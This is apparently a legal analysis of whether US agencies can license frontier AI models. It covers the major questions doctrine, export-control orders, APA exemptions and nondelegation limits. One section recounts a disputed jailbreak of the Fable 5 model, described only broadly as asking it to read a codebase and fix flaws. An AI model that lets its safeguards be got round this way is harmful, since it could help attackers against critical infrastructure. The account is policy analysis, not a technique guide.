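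The difference between Barrett's and Gorsuch's approaches could decide a close AI case. Suppose Congress funds 200 experts to test every frontier model before release and sets a deadline for each test, but never specifies whether the agency may block a model that fails. From the text alone, a judge thinks it 60% likely that the law includes a power to block. Under Barrett's approach, the size of that power is evidence that Congress did not grant it, which might lower the figure to 40%. But the deadline and the testing before release are evidence that Congress did grant it, since they would make less sense if the developer could ignore the result. If they raise the figure to 70%, the agency wins. Gorsuch would probably still rule against the agency, because the law does not clearly grant a power to block.

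### What the votes mean for an AI case

Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine in the tariff case, but six support it. Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined in full, strongly defends the doctrine outside foreign affairs. Licensing an American company's AI model for sale to Americans is mainly a domestic matter, so all six would probably require clear authorization from Congress.

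| Justices | License for domestic release of AI models | AI measure that is mainly about foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Clear authorization | Probably clear authorization, unless the President has independent power |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Clear authorization | Ordinary reading |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary reading | Ordinary reading |

The government would therefore have good reason to present its AI rules as matters of foreign policy or national security. Six justices might then read the statute without demanding special clarity. The government could still lose, since Kagan's group read the tariff statute in the ordinary way and ruled against the President.

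It is less certain how demanding the six would be. Sarinsky, writing in Notice & Comment, counts at least five justices, and perhaps eight, who use the doctrine only to help find the best reading, as Barrett does. Eight looks too high, because it includes the dissenters, and Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine is distinct from routine interpretation. Even five requires counting Kagan's group, which rejects the doctrine, and Roberts, whose opinion Kagan read as demanding special clarity. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, goes further in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review. He considers Barrett's support for the doctrine "nominal at best" and expects the doctrine to matter less than before. An AI agency would be unwise to rely on that prediction, because Barrett has voted against the government in every recent major questions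 case that the government lost.

### Licensing under an old statute

An administration that could not get a licensing bill through Congress might look to existing law for the power to require licenses. One candidate is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which since 1938 has forbidden "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could declare it unfair to release a frontier model without the commission's approval.

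This would very probably fail. The commission has long used the act to pursue companies that mislead or harm consumers, not to decide which products may go on sale, and judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is far from its usual work. Congress has also considered AI licensing proposals since 2023 without passing one. A court could treat that as evidence against the agency's authority, as Roberts did with the climate bills in *West Virginia*, though pending bills are weaker evidence than bills Congress has voted down. In 1941, the Supreme Court refused to let the commission use the same act to regulate candy sales within a single state without a clear mandate.

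The commission's ordinary enforcement is much safer from a major questions challenge. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) warned that a judge might use the doctrine even to stop the commission from holding AI companies to their voluntary safety commitments. But if a company promises to test its models, doesn't, and tells customers it did, a deception case against it would be neither new nor transformative. The commission would be vulnerable to a challenge if it used such cases to impose safety standards the company had never promised to meet.

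The other candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the President direct industry toward national defense and collect information about what industry can produce. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 executive order on AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations, including safety test results and measures to protect the model from theft. The rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

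A reporting rule has a reasonable chance of surviving a major questions challenge. The act expressly lets the government collect information, and the Commerce Department has used it for decades to survey industries that matter to defense. In that respect the rule resembles the vaccine requirement for health-care workers, which the Court upheld. Challengers could argue that the rule was really a first step in regulating AI safety, but it would have left companies free to release whatever they liked. A license requirement under the same act would be far more vulnerable, because the power to collect information about a product does not clearly include the power to forbid it.

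### A new statute that requires licenses

If Congress passed a licensing statute like the one imagined earlier, licensing would still be a decision of vast significance, but Congress would have made it. Even Gorsuch does not require particular words. He said in the Supreme Court's tariff case that "tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods" would all have been clear enough, and "license" is at least as clear. Barrett asked why judges should get in the way if the Constitution permits Congress to grant a power. A developer that thought the law gave the agency too much power would need to object on constitutional grounds rather than under the major questions doctrine.

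The Brookings essay, by two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission, is more pessimistic. It examines a 158-page bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham to create a commission for digital platforms, and concludes that nobody could know whether the commission's important decisions would survive in court. The essay predicts that every company that lost before the commission would call its own case extraordinary, and that settling the standard might take decades of litigation. In the meantime, investors might avoid the AI companies most willing to accept strict rules.

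They did not think Congress could easily solve this by writing a more explicit law. Both had worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and recalled that its ambiguities had been essential to getting the votes. One senator might support a law because "unreasonable risk" sounds strict, and another because it sounds lenient. The essay suggests that governments could instead buy AI only from companies that follow voluntary safety standards.

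The essay is right that vague drafting causes problems, but it probably exaggerates the danger to an agency that Congress creates specifically to license AI. Every case it cites involved an agency using a general statute for something new. It also overstates how active the Court was after *West Virginia* by listing the eviction and workplace vaccine decisions as if they came later, when both came before it. A compromise over the meaning of "unreasonable risk" would leave the agency open to lawsuits over the term but would not make its power to license less clear. The danger would be greater if the senators settled their disagreement by not specifying whether the agency may refuse a license at all.

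### Stretching the new statute

The doctrine becomes a serious threat again when the agency goes beyond the activity Congress meant it to regulate. This could happen if the law lets the agency adjust the threshold of 10^26 operations "as necessary to prevent catastrophic harm".

A few years later, developers can build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, and the agency lowers the threshold to match. The agency would probably win a court challenge, since Congress expected adjustments and the rule still covers the same kind of danger. But if it lowered the threshold to 10^21 operations because someone might combine small models into a dangerous system, hospitals, university laboratories and thousands of small software companies would need licenses. To challenge the rule, they could cite *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), in which the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act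 would have extended its permit power to millions of small sources, including hotels and office buildings. The Act's wording could support that reading, but the Court refused to accept that the agency had such wide power over the economy.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder case. The agency might refuse to license any of them because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. That difference in risk is real, and an agency that explained it while reviewing one model at a time would have a fairly strong legal position. A blanket refusal would look more like a ban on a whole way of doing business. Gorsuch's opinion in the tariff case describes an 1857 Alabama decision about the town of Cahaba, which had express power to license liquor sellers and charged $1,000 for a license. The court held that so high a price amounted to prohibition, which the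 town's charter did not authorize. A state court decision would not bind a federal court on this question, but developers of open-weight models could make the same argument about license conditions they cannot meet.

The agency's legal position would be weakest if it required a license to build any large data center, on the grounds that nobody can train a frontier model without one. That would give an agency of AI testers power over construction, electricity and cloud computing for customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. The Court rejected similar reasoning when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions during the pandemic. Keeping people in their homes may well have slowed the disease, but the agency's job was public health, and Congress had not clearly put it in charge of housing.

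The agency would have one advantage over the EPA, because its statute would be new and judges could not hold a half-century of contrary practice against it. But even a very early rule could fail if it covered an industry that the law does not mention.

### An emergency order

A President might also act without a licensing statute after an AI-assisted attack. Suppose hackers use a model to shut down power in several states, and the President responds by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and forbidding developers from releasing new models without federal permission.

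The words of the act would help this order more than they helped the tariffs. The act never mentions taxes, but it does let the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions, and do so by means of "licenses". It covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, however. An order against selling a model to a Chinese company would fit. An order against selling it to an Ohio hospital would not, unless the government argued that every model on the internet has foreign users. That argument would turn a law about foreign threats into a licensing law for American software, and Roberts's group would almost certainly demand clear authorization for it. (The government's June 2026 order against two Claude models relied on export-control law instead.)

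An emergency would not excuse the President from the doctrine. The government argued in both the student loan and tariff cases that Congress writes emergency laws broadly so that officials can respond to events nobody foresaw. Roberts answered in the tariff case by quoting a 1952 opinion in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago, so a temporary AI license requirement could also last for decades.

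Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, calls Roberts's rejection of an emergency exception a "holding" that challengers can use in other crises. Only three justices joined that part of his opinion. The advice is still sound for domestic emergencies, because a majority had already rejected the argument for an exception in the student loan case. In a case about foreign affairs, Kavanaugh's group would not apply the doctrine at all.

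Congress could avoid most of this dispute by granting the emergency power in advance, as Representatives Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill would. A court could still ask whether a system met the bill's conditions, but the power to shut it down would be clear.

### Whether judges invented the doctrine

Critics say the doctrine has no proper legal basis. Lazarus (2024) accuses the Court of inventing it and finds it ironic that the branch least accountable to voters did so in the name of democracy. Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia* pointed out that the Court had never used the term "major questions doctrine" before. She also argued, as she later did about AI, that Congress writes broad laws on purpose, so a judge who demands more specific wording may defeat Congress's intent.

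Gorsuch replies that the principle is much older than its name. In 1786 an English court heard a case about a company of knife makers that had seized some allegedly shoddy forks. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its members, but the judges held that confiscation was an extraordinary power that Parliament had to grant expressly. In 1897 the US Supreme Court applied a similar principle when the federal railroad commission claimed the power to set rates. Gorsuch thinks Chevron deference hid this tradition for a few decades. Barrett accepts that the old cases show a longstanding habit of expecting clarity, but says that in the federal ones the courts were trying to find out what the legislature meant. Those cases therefore support her milder version of the doctrine at least as well as his.

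The complaint that the doctrine is unpredictable is harder to answer. The Cato Institute's article *West Virginia v. EPA* approves of caution about new uses of old statutes but finds that the decision of the same name gave lower courts little guidance. Capozzi's *Biden v. Nebraska and the Continued Refinement of the Major Questions Doctrine* describes the tests for a major question and for clear permission as still developing. The tariff case did not settle them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) observes that four separate opinions embraced the doctrine in different ways.

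Gorsuch and Kavanaugh used the same four clues: whether the power is new, how officials have read the statute before, whether the action fits their expertise, and whether the wording is obscure. Kavanaugh found that all four favored the President, while Gorsuch found that three went against him. If two supporters of the doctrine can disagree that much, an AI agency's lawyers cannot be confident about any close case.

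Two cases are evidence against the possibility, raised by Brookings, that the doctrine is merely a partisan excuse for striking down Democrats' rules. In the tariff case, three conservative justices used the doctrine against a Republican President. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), an earlier case in the same line of precedent, the Court stopped the Bush administration from using its power over doctors' licenses to prevent assisted suicide.

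Gorsuch's best argument is that Congress can more easily correct a court that wrongly denies an agency a power than one that wrongly reads the power into a statute. Congress would struggle to take a power back because the President could veto the bill, but the President will usually be glad to sign a law granting one. Lazarus objects that Congress is too divided to pass such a law. Congress has not yet passed any AI licensing law, so it would have to act whatever the courts said. His objection would matter more some years after Congress passed one, when the agency met a danger that the statute did not clearly cover and had to ask a divided Congress for more power.

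## Licensing without a statute: the 2026 order against two Claude models

In June 2026 the federal government required a license for two AI models, although Congress had passed no AI licensing law. The Commerce Department used its power over exports, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, including Americans. Opponents and supporters of a licensing agency both cite the episode as evidence for their positions.

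### From a voluntary scheme to a license requirement

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

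That disclaimer applied only to the section that set up the voluntary scheme, and the order left agencies' powers under other laws intact. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic shared only with selected partners, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that was open to the public. Lutnick required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The rule applied to a customer in Toronto and to many of Anthropic's noncitizen employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were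 foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

### What the jailbreak could do

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) summarizes the administration's account, given by David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort.

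Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak behind the order as narrow. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the US government and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. It admitted that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and argued that recalling a model over a narrow one would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

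Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, according to S&P Global (2026), but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and noted that the department's AI testing center does such work. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders judge which account is right.

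Publishing the test results would still have left open what should justify a restriction. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes restricting a model because it adds to what attackers can already do from restricting it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defense works only under the first, narrower approach. The broader approach has some merit, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and comparing a model with every rival takes expertise the government may lack. But if Anthropic was right about what other models could do, the broader approach would have restricted them too. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

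### Private terms for Anthropic and OpenAI

Lutnick partly relented on June 26 with a second letter that let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase he did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the license requirements, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. Fable remained unavailable, but by mid-July it was back in public use with new guardrails that, Londoño writes, more often pass a user's request to a weaker model.

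On the same day as the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but officials asked for a limited preview. Sam Altman told users this was "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

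OpenAI waited twelve days although no letter or license requirement compelled it to, so there was nothing obvious to challenge in court. The episode closely resembles the "governance by email" that Dean Ball predicted in 2024. The request was easier to make because OpenAI had just watched its main competitor lose two products overnight. Kessler made the connection himself in July, saying companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

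The administration reportedly finished the details of that path in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that under secret rules the White House could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way to check. A start-up would also have no way to find out what the government will expect of its first frontier model.

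### Why Commerce called it an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to export "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally announces its controls in public regulations, but it can also tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a certain transaction now needs a license. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the tool as familiar but its use against all foreign nationals everywhere as unprecedented.

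Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the order easily. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows a letter when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It would support an order to keep Fable from a front company for Chinese intelligence, but it fits a ban on Canadians poorly. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better, but a neighboring paragraph requires an interagency process and public notice for identifying such technologies, and the four House members asked whether the department had followed it. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required, because "is informed" letters need not go through the process used for license *applications*.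 That does not explain how the department could designate a new technology without the notice the statute describes.

The larger difficulty is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Three hypothetical foreigners deal with Fable in different ways. An engineer from France works in Anthropic's San Francisco office and handles the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. A programmer in Toronto sends the model questions over the internet. A hacker working for a foreign intelligence service tricks it into writing code that breaks into a power company.

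Commerce has its strongest legal claim in the engineer's case. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anyone with the weights can run the model, but Commerce had never listed Fable's weights as controlled. A Biden-era rule would have covered the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

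The programmer in Toronto never receives the weights, which stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

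The department's most promising reply concerns distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. If a rival can reproduce the model this way, giving access to it may amount to releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing model access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Under the bureau's own regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the controlled source code. The bureau also said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The comparison is persuasive, though distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a program.

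In the hacker's case, Commerce could argue that the exported item is the attack code. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might include a working cyberweapon. But this theory would justify blocking only dangerous answers. To cut off the programmer in Toronto as well, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too unreliable to separate the two users, a point the parties disputed. The letter also restricted the models rather than their answers, and did not identify the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

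Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: export law has always covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability it exists to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to cover remote access, but a weaker reason to think it already has. Commerce also had a less secretive option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control in a category reserved for newly identified technologies and specify the technical features that cause concern. Every developer could then see whether its own model was covered.

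### How the two doctrines would apply

*Loper Bright* would seem to help a challenger. A judge would decide independently what "export" means in the 2018 act, and the department could expect the judge to give little Skidmore weight to a reading it adopted in a private letter after seventeen years of telling companies the opposite. The word "release" comes partly from the department's own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but not to a new reading that takes regulated companies by surprise.

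Commerce would do better on the facts. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, studied the bureau's blacklist of foreign companies and expects courts to keep upholding its broad judgments about national security, because they rest on expertise that judges lack. The 2018 act also lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the dangers that export controls should prevent. A judge would therefore probably accept that an AI model able to break into power companies is a security concern, and focus on whether remote access is an export.

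The order looks vulnerable under the major questions doctrine for several reasons that have mattered in earlier cases. The power was new, officials had long read the law differently, and Congress was still considering a bill that would grant it. In the government's favor, the department has controlled dual-use technology for decades, so the order was fairly close to its usual work. The government would also argue that export control concerns foreign affairs, where, after *Learning Resources*, six justices might not demand clear authorization. A challenger could answer that the order took a product from millions of Americans. Even if that argument failed, the government would have to win on an ordinary reading of "export", which the bureau's own advisory opinions make difficult.

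### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

A challenger might never get a court to consider these arguments in the usual way. Section 4821(a) of the export law (Justia, *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, 2024) exempts actions under it from most of the APA, with two exceptions. The bureau does not have to use notice-and-comment rulemaking, license holders do not get section 558's protections, and courts do not apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. The exemption also covers section 706, on which *Loper Bright* rests. The National Academies described a similar exemption from judicial review in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and noted that no other major export control statute had one.

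Courts still hear claims that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers (*ultra vires*), but such claims rarely succeed. In 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to a Hail Mary pass. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company complained that Commerce had blacklisted it over human rights, which the 2018 act does not list as a ground. The company lost. As Moloney explains, the appeals court thought it enough that the act lets the Commerce Secretary take the actions necessary to carry it out.

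A challenger who brings an *ultra vires* claim must show that the agency clearly lacked the power, while under the major questions doctrine the agency must show that it clearly had it. If a judge thinks "export" could reasonably be read either way, the challenger loses the *ultra vires* claim but wins under the major questions doctrine. It is uncertain which rule a court would apply to an AI model.

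A developer could get a fuller hearing by disobeying the order. The exemption does not cover civil penalties, which require a formal hearing, and a company facing criminal charges could argue that it had exported nothing. But few executives would risk prosecution to test the meaning of "export." Because of the exemption, a developer would find the order harder to overturn than a refusal by an ordinary licensing agency that Congress had created for the purpose, even though Congress has never clearly given Commerce the power to restrict remote access to AI models.

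### What became of the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators. It had built its product with Fable and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in federal court in Washington. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company cannot regain ground lost in such a fast-moving market (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)).

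Legion dropped the suit after the government restored international access, so no judge ruled on whether remote use is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open, and the government can issue another such letter. If it again lifts the order within weeks, the next suit may also end without a ruling.

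### Whether to define the power or withhold it

Critics with very different politics made similar complaints. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the Cato Institute the day after the order, Frazier (2026) objected that the public learned of the order from Anthropic rather than the government, that developers could not have planned for it, that its legal basis was doubtful, and that other companies with similar models had received no such letter. A month later, his colleague Londoño argued that the new approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", because the FDA must at least base its decisions on technical evidence about specific risks. The Center for American Progress called the arrangement de facto licensing but accepted that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos.

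Both organizations asked Congress for a statute. Londoño wants clear criteria that apply only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would consider giving the President a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving the government power to block models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes him as limiting that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the others. He also wanted protection against political favoritism.

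A libertarian can reasonably draw the opposite conclusion. If officials could use an export law to remove a product from the American market, they might do far more with an AI law. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

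The evidence that Lutnick's order was also retaliation is weaker. OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract, had to delay its model too, though for less time and without a threat of prosecution. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude on national security grounds (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

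Supporters of a statute can answer that the government can license models even if a licensing bill fails. But having Congress define the power may not be enough. The 2018 act already lists the purposes of export controls, calls for a transparent and predictable system, and describes a process for emerging technologies. These provisions gave Anthropic little protection because it could not easily enforce any of them in court.

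If Congress had already passed the hypothetical licensing statute, with ordinary APA review, and Fable had held a license, officials could still have suspended the license on June 12 under section 558's public safety exception. They would then have had to give their reasons, including why the jailbreak mattered if other models could find the same flaws, and defend them before a judge. Fable might not have returned any sooner, since lawsuits often take longer than the few weeks it was gone. Other developers would have benefited most, because they could have read the decision and prepared for the same test.

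Such a statute would not cancel the export power. Unless Congress also changed the export law, a Commerce Secretary who wanted to avoid the new law's hearings could send another "is informed" letter. The Center for American Progress recognizes this danger and wants its proposed limits to apply whichever authority the government uses. Without that provision, the Commerce Department could restrict a model the day after an AI licensing agency lost a court case over it.

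## Constitutional limits that better drafting cannot remove

Congress could settle many of these disputes by passing a clear licensing statute, but the Constitution would still restrict how much discretion Congress may leave to an agency and how much power it may give to private auditors. The Constitution also puts the agency's leaders under the President's control and gives a developer facing a fine the right to a jury.

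### How much choice Congress may hand over

The nondelegation doctrine lets Congress give an agency some discretion in carrying out a law, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has required the statute to contain an intelligible principle for the agency to follow. Congress must state its general policy and the limits of the agency's authority clearly enough that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must also give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency needs very little guidance to define a "country elevator" for grain but a good deal to make rules that affect the whole economy, and frontier AI licensing is closer to the latter.

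Most statutes pass this test easily. The Court has struck down only two under the doctrine, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for deciding when. The other let him approve codes of conduct for industries across the country, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy. Since then the Court has upheld many broad grants of power, including the EPA's power to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A case comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

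The case in that title disappointed people who had hoped for a stricter test. It concerned the charge for "universal service" on American phone bills. The FCC collects money from phone companies and uses it to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress never set a rate, and the companies' payments rose from less than 4% of their revenue from interstate and international calls and similar services in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress could not let an agency raise money this way without a fixed rate or a cap.

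In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for six Supreme Court justices that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance. It told the agency to raise a "sufficient" amount, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum. She reasoned that if you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people, you would not expect 500 boxes of pizza. The statute also specified who should benefit and limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. Kagan saw no reason to require a numerical cap, because Congress could satisfy the challengers with a cap of $5 trillion, which would not constrain the agency.

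Kagan's answer to another objection matters more for AI. The challengers argued that the FCC could rewrite the program, because the statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service and lets the agency add principles of its own. Kagan replied that Congress had to allow for new technology, since a program that guaranteed only landlines would be obsolete. The FCC still had to apply the same criteria, and any new principle had to be consistent with the rest of the statute. By that reasoning, Congress could let an AI agency lower its compute threshold as training methods improve, or add a newly discovered danger to a list, if the purposes and criteria in the statute stayed fixed.

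Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought Congress should at least have set the rate of what he considered a tax. He also warned that a phrase that guides an agency in one field can give it almost no guidance in another. He wrote that "public interest" means something in broadcast licensing because the government has to allocate a limited supply of publicly owned airwaves. The Court had found the same phrase inadequate when the FCC used it to raise revenue.

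### Two possible standards for an AI license

Congress might borrow the broadcasting standard and tell the AI agency to license a model if its release is "in the public interest". Under Kagan's approach, courts would read those words in light of the statute's purposes. If the rest of the act dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons, the agency could refuse a model that designs toxins but not one that would put translators out of work. Courts would probably uphold that statute. If the act named no purpose and no other criteria, the agency could refuse either model, or one that criticized the President, and the statute would look much more like the petroleum law the Court struck down in 1935.

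Gorsuch's group might reject even the narrower version. Licensing one AI model does not use up a public resource that another developer needs, and AI licensing has no long tradition that would give the phrase a settled meaning.

A better standard would let the agency license a model only if its "benefits outweigh catastrophic risk". This identifies the harm that worries Congress and specifies what the agency must compare it with, but not how to compare them. The two imaginary agency heads described earlier, whose risk limits differed by a factor of 100, could both claim to follow it. But Kagan accepted that an agency may have to balance a statute's aims, and the Court has long allowed officials "a degree of policy judgment". At least six justices would therefore probably uphold this standard, especially if Congress also defined a catastrophe.

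That would not satisfy the critics who want Congress to choose the level of risk itself. They base their argument on what the founders accepted, but they have not yet persuaded a majority of the Supreme Court to adopt a stricter test.

An agency can lose some of its power even when it defeats a nondelegation challenge, because judges try to read statutes in a way that keeps them constitutional. For decades the FCC had said that it must consider all four of the statute's criteria for a subsidized service, but that a service need not meet every one. Kagan treated the criteria she relied on as separate requirements, which Gorsuch called rewriting the law. A court could similarly uphold a "public interest" licensing standard by reading it to cover only catastrophic dangers. After *Loper Bright*, that reading would bind every later head of the agency.

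The test may also become stricter. According to commentary in Notice & Comment, all three main opinions stress context and the principle that greater power requires more guidance, and lower courts may build on both. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, thought the Court had already reduced the danger of broad delegations by ending Chevron deference and applying the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch answered that those tools do nothing when Congress hands over power "clearly and unmistakably", as it would in an explicit AI licensing law.

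### Who decides when a private auditor fails a model

Many AI proposals would use private auditors because the government has few testers of its own. The House discussion draft of June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress in December, would both do so. The private nondelegation doctrine, a separate rule, limits how much the government can leave to private bodies.

Two coal cases set out the rule. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests were often opposed to those of the companies they regulated. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this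 law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency, which made the decision.

Consumers' Research also argued that the FCC unlawfully delegates power to a private nonprofit corporation, which estimates how much the subsidies will cost each quarter. Kagan found the arrangement lawful because the FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and can review anything it does from scratch. The corporation may not make policy, and it has to ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. Its estimates have no effect until the FCC has reviewed them and turned them into a charge.

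An AI auditor would have a harder job than this corporation, which mostly adds up figures and applies detailed rules. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release takes judgment, so it would be especially important for the agency to make that decision itself. The arrangement's legal safety depends on what happens after an auditor fails a model.

| After the auditor fails a model | Likely result in court |
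|---|---|
| The agency studies the findings and decides whether to refuse the license | Lawful |
| The model stays off the market, but the developer can ask the agency for a fresh decision | Uncertain |
| The auditor's verdict is final | Probably unlawful |
| The verdict is final and rival developers run the auditor | Almost certainly unlawful |

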